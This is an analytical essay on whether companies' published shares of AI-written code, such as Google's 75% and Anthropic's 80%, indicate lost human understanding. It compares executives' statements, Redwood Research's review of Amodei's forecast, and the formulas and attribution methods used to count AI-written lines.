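# The Share of Code Written by AI as a Measure of Lost Human Understanding

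## The question and the terms it needs

Since 2024, large technology companies have published estimates of how much of their new code AI writes. In April 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put the company's figure at 75%, up from 25% in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). Engineers must still approve the code, and the percentage covers only Google's new code, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026).

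An AI-written share is the percentage of a stated body of new code that somebody attributes to AI. It means little without the unit (lines, characters or proposed changes), the scope (a whole company, one team or only code that ends up in a product) and the attribution, meaning the rule or tool used to decide whether a piece of code counts as AI's.

People draw opposite conclusions from these numbers. Some think programmers understand their own products less as they release more code they never thought through. *The rise of “comprehension debt” in the age of AI coding* (Bailey, 2026) argues that AI speeds up output while eroding developers' understanding. The research firm Coleman Parkes surveyed companies and concluded that coding agents had moved the main bottleneck from writing code to debugging, comprehending and maintaining it, according to *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging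 and Failure Rates* (InfoQ, 2026). Undo, which commissioned the survey, sells tools for tracing the causes of software faults, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

Others think the engineer's job is changing. Pichai calls Google's way of working "truly agentic", meaning that engineers now supervise teams of AI agents instead of prompting an AI for each piece of code. *Microsoft engineer claims 'typing code is absolutely over'* (Hale, 2026) reports a similar view from inside Microsoft. On this view, engineers can direct and check code without typing it and lose nothing that matters, just as an architect can know which walls hold up the roof without laying bricks.

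Both camps can accept the 75%. They disagree about whether it is evidence of how well people understand the software they are responsible for. This understanding matters because somebody has to repair the software when it fails. Ewerlöf (2026), in *Coding is NOT solved*, argues that owning software depends on understanding it, and that people cannot hand that understanding over to AI. He allows three cases in which nobody needs to read the code: a proof of concept, software for one's own use, and cyber attacks, where the risk falls on other people. Most of what a large company sells falls outside these cases.

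### How code reaches a product

A team of programmers works on a shared body of source code, called the codebase. They keep it in a version-control system (usually a program called Git), which stores every past state of the code and records who changed what and when. A programmer who wants to fix a fault or add a feature takes a copy, edits it and tries it out on her own machine. The code she writes there is a draft, and much of it never enters the codebase. She may throw an experiment away, or write a short script to tidy a data file and run it only once.

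When she finishes a coherent piece of work, she records it as a commit, a dated set of changes with a short message saying what she changed and, ideally, why. She then opens a pull request, a proposal to add one or more commits to the shared codebase, which shows the old and new lines next to each other. Automatic tests usually run at this point. In the code review that follows, a colleague, an AI tool or both read the proposed change, ask questions, request corrections and eventually approve it. Somebody then merges the pull request, which makes the change part of the codebase. In an online service, merged code can reach users the same day.

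This procedure records who submitted the code. In *The Substrate Collapse*, an independent researcher's paper on how organisations estimate who knows their code, Wheeler (2026) observes that a person may merge an agent's work after working out how it functions, after skimming it, or without reviewing it at all. The version-control entry can look the same in all three cases.

### Three stages of AI help

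Code completion came first, with tools such as GitHub Copilot in 2021. As a person types, the tool suggests the next few words or lines, and one keystroke accepts them. The person still decides what the program should do and in what order, and sees every suggestion when accepting it, though perhaps only for a second.

With chat, which spread after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, she describes a problem in ordinary language and gets back a block of code, often with an explanation. She copies in what she wants, renames things and repairs what does not fit. To do this, she usually has to read at least the parts of the new code that connect to the rest of the program. She can also paste in a colleague's code and ask what it does, so she can use chat to learn about code as well as to write it.

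A coding agent takes an instruction such as "let customers pay in instalments", looks through the codebase, plans the work, edits perhaps twenty files, runs the tests, corrects its own errors and opens a pull request. The person writes the instruction, answers questions along the way and judges the result. She may have several agents running at once. The procedure no longer requires her to look at any particular line. She can study the whole change, or she can read the agent's summary, see that the tests pass and approve it.

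Most programmers mix these ways of working, sometimes within an afternoon, and an AI-written share counts them together. If the share is 50%, the programmer has at least glanced at every AI-written line when those lines are completions she accepted, but she may have seen none of them when they come from agents' pull requests.

### What it means to understand code

"Understanding" sounds like a state of mind, which would make it hopeless to measure. It is more useful to define it by what a person can do. Wheeler lists the kinds of evidence that researchers on program comprehension accept, and behind his list stands an older idea of the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur, who argued in 1985 that programmers build a working theory of their program: how it behaves, why it has the shape it has, and how to change it without breaking it. Put together, these give four abilities. Take, as an invented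 example, the part of an online shop that works out delivery charges. A person who understands it can:

- predict behaviour, for instance say what the shop will charge for a basket that contains only a gift card, without running the program;
- locate where a change belongs, for instance name the file and the function in which a surcharge for remote islands should go;
- explain a design choice, for instance why the program rounds the charge for each item before adding the items up (because customers can return single items, and each refund has to match a line on the invoice);
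- modify the code safely, for instance change the rounding and know in advance that the refund code needs the same change.

A person can have some of these abilities without the others. A newcomer who has run the program many times may predict its behaviour well but have no idea why it rounds where it does. The person who designed it five years ago may remember the reasons but have forgotten where anything is. Understanding is therefore a matter of degree, and it always concerns a particular piece of code. The definition does not include having typed the code, so it leaves open whether people can understand what AI wrote for them. Testing for these abilities is harder than listing them. Wheeler warns that people can appear to understand code without understanding it, much as a student can pass an examination on a subject she does not understand.

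A team's understanding is more than the average of its members'. No one person understands all of a large product, or needs to. For each part it depends on, the team needs someone who has the four abilities and can be reached when that part fails. Suppose five engineers who each know all of a small system divide it so that each knows only a fifth. Each now understands less, but the team can still answer any question about its software as long as none of the five leaves.

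The truck factor measures this exposure as the smallest number of developers whose departure would cripple a project. Wheeler cites a 2016 estimate by Guilherme Avelino and colleagues that the truck factor was two or fewer in about two-thirds of 133 popular code repositories. Their method infers who understands the code from who wrote it, which is an imperfect guide, but the result suggests that team understanding was thin in many projects years before coding agents existed. Anyone who claims that AI has made it thinner needs to compare against that baseline.

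Comprehension debt is code that a team depends on but nobody on the team understands. (Some writers prefer "cognitive debt" or "epistemic debt".) The word "debt" fits because the problems come later, typically when the code breaks or has to change. Researchers can test an individual's understanding of a fragment of code with some confidence. Wheeler finds no working instrument for testing a whole team's understanding of a whole system, which is the scale at which companies publish the share of their code written by AI.

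### What a stand-in has to do

A proxy is something easy to measure that stands in for something people cannot measure directly. Teachers use exam marks as a proxy for learning. The marks are useful as long as they rise when pupils learn more, stay level when pupils learn nothing new, and are hard to raise by other means, such as a leaked exam paper. The share of code written by AI would be an inverse proxy, since a high share is supposed to indicate low understanding, but the same requirements apply.

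A proxy should change when its target changes. If half of a team's experienced engineers leave in one month, or overworked reviewers begin to approve changes unread, the team's understanding drops sharply, but the AI-written share of its code may stay the same.

The measure should also stay constant when the loss of understanding does. If a company starts counting code pasted from a chat window as AI-written, its share jumps, although nobody there understands any less. The share can also rise with little loss of understanding when agents take over work that taught people little, such as renaming a function in two thousand places.

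Finally, a measure should be hard to raise without a change in the thing it measures. The AI-written share is weak here because companies want it to rise. Semafor reported that Meta was aiming for a level similar to Google's by the middle of 2026. Staff with such a target can meet it by letting agents produce long-winded code or by routing trivial edits through an AI tool. Unlike inflated exam marks, which give false comfort, a share inflated this way gives a false alarm, because it has risen for reasons unrelated to what anyone understands.

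According to *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz* (Fraga, 2026), by October 2026 Pichai himself no longer considered the percentage relevant at Google, which now tracks productivity and quality instead. Those two metrics do not measure understanding.

### The inference in three steps

Commentators who treat a rising share as a sign of lost understanding seldom spell out their reasoning. Written out, it runs as follows:

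1. The figure measures how much of the new code AI wrote.
2. People understand code that AI wrote for them less well than code they wrote themselves.
3. Therefore, when the figure rises, people's understanding of their software falls.

To check whether a company's figure measures the share of code AI wrote, one has to know how the company counts and compare its number with outside estimates made by other methods. These numbers can differ widely because they cover different things. EconoTimes compares Google's 75% with a survey by the code-checking company Sonar, whose respondents put the average at 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. Sonar asked about code that AI "generated or significantly assisted", which is broader than code AI "wrote".

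The claim that people understand AI's code less well depends on the authorship inference, the step from "this person wrote the code" to "this person understands it". Arguments about how writing code affects the writer's mind are relevant, but experiments can test the inference more directly. Researchers can ask some people to write a program themselves and others to have an AI write it, then test everyone on what the program will do, where they would change it, and why it works the way it does. The comprehension gap is the difference between the two groups' results.

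Even a solid comprehension gap does not by itself deliver the conclusion, and a little arithmetic shows why. Let *s* be the AI-written share, *h* people's average understanding of the code they wrote, and *a* their average understanding of the code AI wrote for them, both on a scale from 0 to 100. Average understanding of all the new code is then

(1 − *s*) × *h* + *s* × *a*, which equals *h* − *s* × (*h* − *a*).

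The expression in the last bracket is the comprehension gap. If it is zero, the share has no effect on understanding. If *h* is 80 and *a* is 60 (invented numbers), then a rise in the share from 25% to 75% lowers average understanding from 75 to 65. This is the pessimists' argument, and it is valid as long as *h* and *a* stay constant. But over the same period engineers might learn to review more carefully, or use AI to explain unfamiliar code. If that raises *a* from 60 to 75, average understanding ends a little over 76, slightly higher than at the start. If reviewers instead grow careless and *a* falls to 40, the average drops to 50, far below the 65 expected from the change in share alone.

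The last step therefore depends on what happens to *a* while the share is rising, which a laboratory session of an hour or two cannot show. The evidence has to come from observing working teams over months to see how long reviewers spend on AI-written changes, how much they alter before merging, and how many changes nobody reads. The most informative observation would be how teams cope when their software fails in a way they have not seen before. Wheeler proposes a similar test but concedes that nobody can run it until there is a measure of understanding for whole teams.

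The formula also covers only new code, but a team has to understand all the code it runs, including code it merged years ago. A company's share might stay at 75% for five years. If the comprehension gap is real and nobody closes it later by studying the code, the company adds poorly understood code every month, and its people's understanding of the whole codebase keeps falling while the published share stays the same.

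## What companies have said since 2024

Outsiders cannot measure how much of a company's private code is written by AI, so almost everything the public knows about that share comes from the company's executives. They usually give the figure in one spoken sentence on an earnings call or at a conference. The wording of that sentence matters as much as the number, and it changes from one occasion to the next, even at the same company.

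### Google

On the quarterly earnings call of Google's parent company Alphabet on 29 October 2024, Pichai said that more than a quarter of Google's new code was "generated by AI, then reviewed and accepted by engineers" (quoted in Futurism from the published transcript). McKenna (2024), in *Over 25% of Google's code is now written by AI*, wrote that some critics were accusing technology companies of praising AI on such calls without showing any effect on productivity or savings. Pichai's figure was a response to that criticism.

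Six months later, the description had changed. On 24 April 2025, an analyst asked where Google was using generative AI internally and whether it could supplement the workforce. According to the transcript of Alphabet's *2025 Q1 Earnings Call* (2025), Pichai recalled his earlier number as about 25% of checked-in code (code that has entered the shared codebase) that "involves people accepting AI-suggested solutions", and said it was now "well over 30%". This wording describes code completion and is looser than "generated by AI". If an engineer accepts one suggested line in a change of a hundred lines, the change involves an accepted suggestion, and it is unclear from Pichai's wording whether Google counts the line or the whole change.

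The next figure came from Alphabet's chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, on 29 October 2025. In Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025), a JP Morgan analyst asked where the company could save money to make room for the fast-rising cost of its data centres. Ashkenazi cited slower growth in headcount, better use of office space, and productivity from AI, with "nearly half of all code generated by AI". Because she left out the word "new", her statement taken literally meant that AI had produced nearly half of all the code Google has built up since the 1990s. She must have meant new code, but the slip shows how casually executives handle the number.

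On 4 February 2026, in Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026), Ashkenazi used the figure again when another analyst asked about savings. She said about 50% of the code was "written by agents, coding agents" and then reviewed by Google's engineers. If agents alone had written half of the code, completions would have brought AI's total well above half. More probably, she was describing the autumn figure in a new way.

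Pichai gave the best-known figure on 22 April 2026, in the opening keynote of a Google Cloud customer conference (Google Cloud, 2026). He said that "nearly 75% of all new code" at Google was now "AI generated and approved by engineers", up from 50% the previous fall, though most headlines left out the word "nearly".

Google's share took a year to rise from a quarter to about half. If Ashkenazi's February figure was current, the share then rose another 25 points in only eleven weeks. Agents may have spread that quickly, since many engineers began to hand them whole tasks in early 2026. Ashkenazi may also have repeated an old number, or Google may have begun to count differently. The public statements are consistent with all three explanations.

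Pichai left the percentage out of his prepared remarks for Google's next two earnings calls after the April keynote. A week after the keynote, he told investors that engineers were directing "fully autonomous digital task forces" (Pichai, 2026, *Q1 2026 earnings call*). In July he described the speed of a single project instead, saying that a team working on the Chrome browser expected to finish in three months a restructuring of code that it had planned to spend two years on (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*). On 21 October 2026 EconoTimes was still citing April's 75% for Google, although Fraga reported that by that month Pichai no longer thought the percentage relevant.

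### Microsoft, OpenAI, Snap and Meta

On 29 April 2025, in a conversation with Mark Zuckerberg at Meta's developer conference LlamaCon, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, guessed that software had written 20 to 30% of the code in Microsoft's repositories (its stored codebases), at least for some projects. His estimate covers existing code, whereas Pichai had talked about new code a few days earlier. Because Nadella said "software" rather than AI, the estimate could also include repetitive code generated by ordinary programs, which programmers have used for decades. Zuckerberg had no figure for Meta, but he expected AI to do perhaps half of the development work within a year.

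In OpenAI's first widely repeated statement, chief executive Sam Altman said in October 2025 that "Codex users" were writing almost all of the company's new code. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent. An engineer who asks Codex one question in a week and types all her code herself is still a Codex user, so all her code would count. Altman's statement describes how widely OpenAI's programmers have adopted the tool, but it is easily mistaken for a claim that Codex writes almost all the code.

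OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at an event held by the investment firm Sequoia Capital in spring 2026 that AI writes roughly 80% of OpenAI's code. He added that it was hard to know what percentage AI was not writing. The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* (2026) gives two possible readings of the figure. AI tools may write 80% of the lines that enter OpenAI's codebase, or AI may play some part in 80% of the coding work, such as completing a line, suggesting a tidier version or drafting something that a person then rewrites. The Next Web thinks Brockman's added remark fits the second reading better. That seems right, because someone who had counted the lines would know what percentage AI had not written.

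Brockman had also used the number 80 in an interview early that April, when he described a turning point in December 2025. He said models had gone from being able to do about 20% of typical engineering tasks to about 80%. That is an estimate of what AI could do, while a company's AI-written share depends on how much work its engineers actually give to AI. Someone who heard both interviews could easily confuse the two figures.

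There is less public information about Meta and Snap, the maker of Snapchat. In April 2026 Semafor put Snap's share of AI-written code at 65%, citing a report by Human-Readable AI, and said Snap had immediately cut its planned headcount. For Meta, Semafor gave only the target for mid-2026.

### Anthropic and the 90% forecast

The longest argument over such a number began in March 2025, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said in an interview that he thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months. In twelve months, he said, "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it. He added that programmers would still have to specify what a program should do and make the overall design decisions.

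In September, when the six months ended, Amodei said that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was writing "70, 80, 90%" of the company's code. He complained that people had thought his prediction false because Anthropic had not fired 90% of its engineers. In an October interview with Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, he said the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and a number of companies it worked with. When Benioff began to restate this as 90% of all code at Anthropic, Amodei interrupted to say that it held "on many teams", though not uniformly. Several news outlets then reported the claim without that qualification.

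Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* took up the question later that month. Redwood is a non-profit organisation that works on the risks of advanced AI, and it concluded that the prediction had not come true. Its answer depends on what goes into the count:

- On a minority of teams at Anthropic, AI wrote around 90% of the merged lines.
- Across the whole company, AI's share of merged lines was much lower, "more like 50%".
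- If the count takes in everything that was at all useful, including scripts that somebody runs once and throws away, the share was probably closer to 90% than to 50%.

Redwood Research judged the forecast by merged code, because most people mean that when they ask how much a programmer has written. Two of its other choices favored the forecast. It took "the code" to mean Anthropic's own, although Amodei had seemed to mean programming in general, where the forecast would look far worse. It also counted code that nobody would have bothered to write without AI, as long as it was the kind of code an employee might have written.

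Redwood Research based these estimates on Amodei's public statements, a conference remark by an Anthropic employee (who had also said 90%, which Redwood considers false) and private conversations with people at the company, not on measurements. Outsiders cannot check the 50% figure. But Amodei's own correction to Benioff supports the main point, because if 90% holds on many teams but not on others, the company's average is below 90%.

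Redwood also estimated how wrong the forecast was. If Amodei's middle estimate was about four and a half months, he was giving the forecast about a 65% chance of coming true within six. Redwood expected it to take nine to fifteen months, or until some time between December 2025 and June 2026.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay on how far AI has taken over the work of developing AI, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released its agent Claude Code as a preview. A footnote explains that the public estimate of 90% or more by Anthropic's leaders includes scripts and experimental code, while the 80% covers only lines merged to production, meaning the code that runs the company's products and systems. Redwood had drawn the same distinction seven months earlier.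 Anthropic calls its 80% conservative because its system for attributing lines to Claude misses some of them. Even so, the company was not claiming 90% of merged code fourteen months after Amodei's forecast, so by the stricter count the forecast took more than twice the longest time he gave, if it came true at all.

Amodei's prediction still circulated without its qualifications. In its spring 2026 article on Brockman, The Next Web wrote that Amodei had said the year before that AI was writing 90% of the code at Anthropic, "with a target of 100% within months". Amodei had described AI writing essentially all code as a possibility, something that "may" be the case in a year, rather than a target.

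The same essay reports that in the second quarter of 2026 the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Suppose she merged 100 lines a day in 2024, nearly all of them her own. She now merges 800, and if Claude wrote 80% of those, 160 lines a day come from somewhere else. At 90% it would be 80 lines. This is a crude estimate of what she writes herself, because ordinary code generators produce some of the remaining lines and the attribution system misses some of Claude's. One employee whom Anthropic quotes had not written any code for about five months. But the estimate shows that AI's share of a company's code can rise from almost nothing to over 80% while the amount people write themselves falls much less than the percentage suggests. The 640 lines a day that Claude adds in the 80% example are additional code for somebody to understand, and the engineer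 who merges them is responsible for all of them.

### What the speakers stood to gain

All of these companies had reasons to want a high number. The clearest example is Alphabet's spending on data centres and equipment. In April 2025 it expected to spend about $75 billion that year, and in February 2026 it announced $175 billion to $185 billion for 2026. Investors want to see what spending on that scale buys, and both times Ashkenazi gave the AI-written share, an analyst had just asked her about savings. Pichai gave the 75% figure in Las Vegas to companies that might buy Google's AI products. He introduced it by explaining that Google wants to be "customer zero" for its own technologies, so the figure also helped to promote them.

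Microsoft sells GitHub Copilot, OpenAI sells Codex and Anthropic sells Claude Code, so each company's percentage also advertises its product. The Next Web adds that OpenAI raised $122 billion in 2026, was seeking a stock-market listing at a value of perhaps $1 trillion, and was justifying its spending on computing power largely with claims like Brockman's. Snap gave its figure alongside a cut in planned hiring, for which a high share of AI-written code is a convenient explanation.

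Amodei had a more personal stake. Redwood Research points out that he gained from the impression that his forecast had come true and that AI was progressing fast. It recommends putting little trust in his offhand remarks on such matters. It does trust precise claims in Anthropic's system cards (the reports that developers publish with a new model), because a false statement there would have to get past more checks before publication. It asked Anthropic to publish the share of its code written by AI in a similar document and to explain what it had counted.

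The 2026 essay partly meets this request. A high figure would help its case, since it argues that AI is already speeding up the development of AI and uses the 80% as one of its main pieces of evidence. But it gives the lower of two available figures, 80% rather than 90%, and explains the difference. It says that the eightfold rise in code "almost certainly" overstates the gain in productivity. It also reports a poll of 130 research staff, who put their output at about four times what it would have been without AI, and says that the true figure was probably lower.

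Speakers with an interest in a large number can choose a description that produces one, such as "involves" or "Codex users", without saying anything untrue. This is more of a danger than false numbers. Having an interest in a number doesn't make it false, and executives who misstate a present fact to investors can end up in court.

### What a target does to the number

A company can also make a high share of AI-written code an internal goal, as Meta did. Han-Chung Lee, a machine-learning engineer cited by The Next Web, argues that companies typically produce rosy internal figures about AI to hit adoption targets, and that nobody outside can audit those figures. Even when a company counts honestly, a target's effect on human understanding of the code depends on how the staff meet it.

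Suppose a team merges 20,000 lines of code a month, half of them written by agents, and its managers want to raise the AI-written share to 75% by the summer. One way to do this is for engineers to dictate edits to agents. For example, an engineer notices that an online shop shows Swiss customers the wrong currency sign, and she knows which line to change and what it should say. She can make the edit herself in ten seconds, or she can dictate it to an agent, which takes a little longer but counts as AI-written. If the team dictates 5,000 of the 10,000 lines it would otherwise have typed, the share reaches 75%, and every engineer still knows what changed and why.

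The team can also reach 75% by still typing its own 10,000 lines and having agents write 20,000 more, because agents would then have written 30,000 of 40,000 lines. Redwood Research warns that AI makes it easy to generate large amounts of low-value code this way, which raises the percentage but adds little to what the company gets done. The extra code may be harmless if it is temporary, like a page that displays test results for one week and can be deleted without anybody having understood it. If the team's product comes to depend on the extra code, the target has created comprehension debt.

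Third, an engineer under pressure to reach 75% may give an agent the part of the work she would have learned most from, such as designing a new payment system, and approve the result because the tests pass. In this case, understanding has fallen. The share is 75% in all three cases, so a manager who sees only the percentage cannot tell which has happened.

Anthropic says that it does not reward people for the number of lines they write, and that they produce more because they use AI to write more. This removes one motive for padding, but a company that doesn't reward lines can still expect its staff to use its own product wherever they can. Even without a bonus or a formal target, staff at an AI developer might push their use of AI beyond what saves time. Redwood Research mentions two reasons for this, which are that they want to learn how to get the most out of AI and that they are testing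 the company's product on themselves.

### Comparing the statements

Placed in order of date, with the words that define them, the statements look less like a single series than the headline numbers do.

| Date | Company and speaker | Share | What the speaker counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Google, Pichai | more than 25% | new code "generated by AI" |
| April 2025 | Google, Pichai | well over 30% | checked-in code that "involves" accepted AI suggestions |
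| April 2025 | Microsoft, Nadella | 20 to 30% | code in its repositories, on some projects, from "software" |
| September 2025 | Anthropic, Amodei | "70, 80, 90%" | code written at Anthropic |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, Altman | almost all | new code by "Codex users" |
| October 2025 | Anthropic, Amodei | 90% | code "on many teams" |
| October 2025 | Google, Ashkenazi | nearly 50% | "all code" |
| February 2026 | Google, Ashkenazi | about 50% | code "written by agents" |
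| April 2026 | Snap | 65% | AI-generated code |
| April 2026 | Google, Pichai | nearly 75% | new code, "approved by engineers" |
| Spring 2026 | OpenAI, Brockman | roughly 80% | the company's code |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | more than 80% | lines merged to production |

The share of code written by AI has clearly risen. Google's figure roughly tripled in eighteen months, and Anthropic's went from a few per cent to more than 80% in fifteen. Looser counting might explain part of these increases, but hardly all. Even Redwood Research, which set out to show that Amodei had exaggerated, estimated that AI wrote about half of Anthropic's merged code, up from almost none eight months earlier.

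Going by these statements, AI wrote about half the code at both Google and Anthropic in October 2025. By the following spring, the companies that gave a figure put it between 65% and a little over 80%. These are technology companies, most of which sell AI tools, so their figures are a poor guide to AI's share of the code at a bank or a hospital.

These figures do not support a ranking of the companies. Google's 75% and Anthropic's 80% are only five points apart, and the two companies may well count differently. In October 2025, the figure for Anthropic alone ranged from about 50% to about 90%, depending on whether one counted merged lines or every useful script. Few companies have explained how they count.

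The companies have said very little about how well people understand the code. Google's executives usually mention that engineers review or approve it, but not how closely they read it. Anthropic comes closest to the subject, describing good code as code that works and that another engineer can understand and build on. Many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by May 2026. Those opinions concern the code's quality, including its readability, but not whether anyone has read it.

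The essay includes one comment on what the work is like, from an employee who wrote in an internal discussion that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." Anthropic presents this as an individual view, and one remark cannot represent the whole company. It is still a more direct report on understanding than any of the percentages in the table.

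## How a share of AI-written code is calculated

A few companies have published the formulas they use to calculate the share of their code written by AI, in research papers, a footnote and the manuals for the coding tools they sell. These formulas can give very different percentages for the same work.

### Google's two measures

Google's engineers have been more precise than its executives. Chandra and Tabachnyk (2024), in *AI in software engineering at Google*, reported in June of that year that code completion was helping to write 50% of the characters in the company's code. They calculated this as:

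accepted AI characters ÷ (accepted AI characters + characters typed by hand)

Suppose an engineer types 600 characters and accepts AI suggestions that add another 600. Her AI-written share is 50%. It stays at 50% if she also pastes in 2,000 characters from another file, because Google leaves pasted text out of this calculation.

Chandra and Tabachnyk also gave an acceptance rate of 37%, which is the proportion of suggestions that engineers accept among those that stay on the screen for more than 750 milliseconds while the engineer is not typing. This rate is easy to mistake for a share of code. If an engineer accepts 37 out of 100 such suggestions, each 20 characters long, she adds 740 AI-written characters. Her AI-written share is 50% if she types another 740 characters herself that day and 9% if she types 7,400, but her acceptance rate is 37% in both cases.

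Meta had used nearly the same formula a year earlier for its completion tool, CodeCompose. *AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale* (2023) reported a share of 8%, excluding large pastes and refactors (restructurings of existing code), and cited 3% for Google. *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (2025) repeats the June 2024 formula and reports that Google's share had reached 67% by January 2025.

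Pichai told investors in October 2024, between those two Google publications, that AI generated "more than a quarter" of new code. He must have been using a different measure, unless AI's share at Google halved over the summer and then more than doubled by the new year.

Google has not publicly explained how it calculates the figures its executives quote. On its blog, Google wrote that AI "helps generate" 30% of new code, without saying how much help code must receive to be counted. CRN's *Google Q1 2025 Earnings* (2025) reported Pichai's April 2025 figure as the proportion of employees who accept AI-suggested code. Pichai had spoken of checked-in code, so CRN was probably mistaken, but no published definition confirms this.

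In October 2024 Pichai said that engineers had "reviewed and accepted" the code. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse #113* took this to mean that no AI-generated code went into Google's products without human review. If Pichai meant code review, his 25% covers code that is at least close to merging. The engineers' formula counts a character as soon as somebody accepts it in the editor. *Smart Paste* (Nguyen, Herzog and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a Google tool that adapts pasted code to its new surroundings, found that only 54% of the characters from accepted completions were still in the file half an hour later.

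Pasted text may explain even more of the difference. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Google's engineers paste code four times more often than they type it. If the same ratio holds for characters, 400 pasted characters accompany every 100 typed ones. A 50% share under the June 2024 formula means 100 accepted AI characters for every 100 typed, so including pastes in the total lowers the share to 100 out of 600, or 17%. The 67% share of January 2025 falls to 200 out of 700, or 29%. Pichai's "more than a quarter" is between the two, so pastes alone could account for the gap. This does not prove that he counted pasted text, and the ratio may hold for the number of times engineers paste and type rather than the number of characters.

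### Counting finished code

Anthropic counts code much later in its life. For its figure of over 80% in May 2026, Anthropic used:

lines merged to production that it can attribute to Claude ÷ all lines merged to production

Anthropic calls this share conservative both because attribution has gaps and because the lines not credited to Claude include code that ordinary programs generated. Suppose Anthropic merges 1,000 lines and credits Claude with 800. Of the other 200, a build tool generated 100, people typed 50, and Claude wrote 50 that the system missed. The published share would be 80%, but Claude wrote 850 of the 900 lines written by either people or Claude, or 94%. These numbers are invented because Anthropic has not published the real split.

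JetBrains, which makes programming editors, reports an "AI contribution rate" to its customers. JetBrains' *AI activity and impact* gives the formula as:

committed AI-generated lines ÷ (committed AI-generated lines + committed human-authored lines)

This count includes lines as soon as they are committed, before any colleague has reviewed them, so the total can include code that never gets into a product. JetBrains defines human lines as those that human users commit. Taken literally, this definition counts a build tool's output as human-written whenever a person commits it.

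### One week, four shares

A small example shows how much these decisions matter. Suppose a team merges 1,000 lines of code in one week. People typed 300 of them, code completion supplied 100, a coding agent wrote 400, and a build tool generated 200. That week, the agent also wrote 3,000 lines of scripts that somebody ran once and never merged.

| What the company counts | AI lines | All lines counted | AI-written share |
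|---|---|---|---|
| Merged code, agent only | 400 | 1,000 | 40% |
| Merged code, all AI | 500 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Merged code, all AI, without the build tool's output | 500 | 800 | 62.5% |
| Merged code and scripts, all AI | 3,500 | 4,000 | 87.5% |

An executive could truthfully announce any of these four numbers. All four rows describe the same week, so the engineers understand their code equally well in each. A company that reported 40% one year and 87.5% the next might have changed only how it counts.

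The third row is the most useful for judging what people understand, because the team has to maintain the 800 lines that people and AI wrote. It can regenerate the other 200 with the build tool, and it will never need the 3,000 lines of scripts. But the third row doesn't show how closely anybody read the agent's 400 lines.

### Characters, lines and pull requests

Suppose an engineer types `total = price *` and then accepts the suggestion `quantity` to complete the line. AI has supplied 8 of the 24 characters, or a third. A company that counts whole lines has to credit the line to either the engineer or AI. When JetBrains counts accepted lines, it treats a partly accepted line as a whole one, so it would credit the entire line to AI.

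Lines also vary in how much they contain. In many programming languages, a closing bracket goes on its own line, and an agent that spreads its code out produces more of these lines. Anthropic's dashboard for Claude Code customers therefore does not count empty lines or lines of three characters or fewer.

The same dashboard reports the percentage of merged pull requests that contain at least one line by Claude Code. Suppose the team in the example merged its 1,000 lines in 20 pull requests, and the agent wrote at least one line in 18 of them. The agent's share is then 90% by pull request and 40% by line. A share of commits can overstate the agent's contribution in the same way, and it also rises if an agent splits its work into many small commits.

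The share of pull requests that contain AI-written code is a good measure of how widely a team has adopted an AI tool, but a poor measure of understanding, because one AI-written line in a 300-line change hardly affects how well the author knows the rest.

### What goes into the total

Whether to count only merged code or everything AI writes makes the largest difference in the example, as it did in Redwood Research's estimates for Anthropic, which were about 50% for merged code and nearer 90% for everything. Redwood Research also had to exclude some code that no employee would think of as the company's software, such as programs that AI models write as exercises during their own training, and an AI developer that counted those could report almost any share it liked.

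Tools that count accepted lines have a similar problem on a smaller scale. Swarmia's *Claude Code activity breakdown*, a guide from a company that sells software for measuring engineering teams, points out that an engineer might accept 200 lines from Claude Code before submitting a 10-line pull request. She may have tried several approaches and thrown most of them away. Dividing all accepted AI lines by the lines in the codebase would therefore not give a meaningful share.

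Even a count of committed code can include work that matters little. Cognition's *Percentage of Code Written* describes the formula for the company's AI code editor, Windsurf. It warns that people trying the tool on toy projects can noticeably raise their whole organisation's figure. Cognition also counts documentation as code, and its users often have AI write a lot of documentation.

Some code is written by conventional programs rather than by a person or an AI model. Programmers often describe a data format in a few lines and have a program turn the description into thousands of lines of code. Other programs write lock files, which list the exact version of every outside component a project uses. Anthropic counts generated code as not written by Claude when it calculates its own share, but its customer dashboard excludes such files. If the two methods were otherwise identical, the dashboard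 would therefore show a higher percentage for the same codebase.

Including code generated by non-AI tools, such as lock files, in the total lowers the AI-written share without making the rest of the code any easier to understand. People did not read these files line by line before AI either.

Pasted code is harder to classify because it can come from anywhere. Google leaves it out, Meta left out large pastes, and Cognition credits large pastes and moved files to nobody. This makes sense when an engineer copies a function from one file to another, since nobody has written anything new. But if a programmer pastes 40 lines from ChatGPT, Google's formula leaves them out, although AI wrote every one. These formulas can therefore miss much of the AI help that people got through chat.

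### Who gets credit for a line

After deciding what to count, a company has to work out whether a person or an AI wrote each line. Version control alone doesn't show that, so companies try to match finished code with records of what their AI tools produced.

Anthropic's dashboard calculates the share after a pull request merges. It takes the lines that the pull request added and looks for Claude Code sessions that edited the same files between 21 days before the merge and two days after it. It then compares the two sets of lines, ignoring differences in spacing, quotation marks and capital letters. It doesn't count code as Claude's if developers have changed it by more than 20%, or if Claude wrote it a month before the merge.

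Cursor, another AI code editor, stores a signature of every line its AI suggests. According to Cursor's *Usage Analytics*, it compares these signatures with the lines the same person later commits, and puts every line it can't match in a category called "Other". That category can include lines typed by a person, generated by a build tool or written by a competitor's coding agent. Cursor keeps the signatures on the user's computer, so commits made from its command-line tool have to come from the same machine that produced the code. To count non-AI lines, Cursor subtracts the AI lines from the total, according to its *AI Code Tracking API*.

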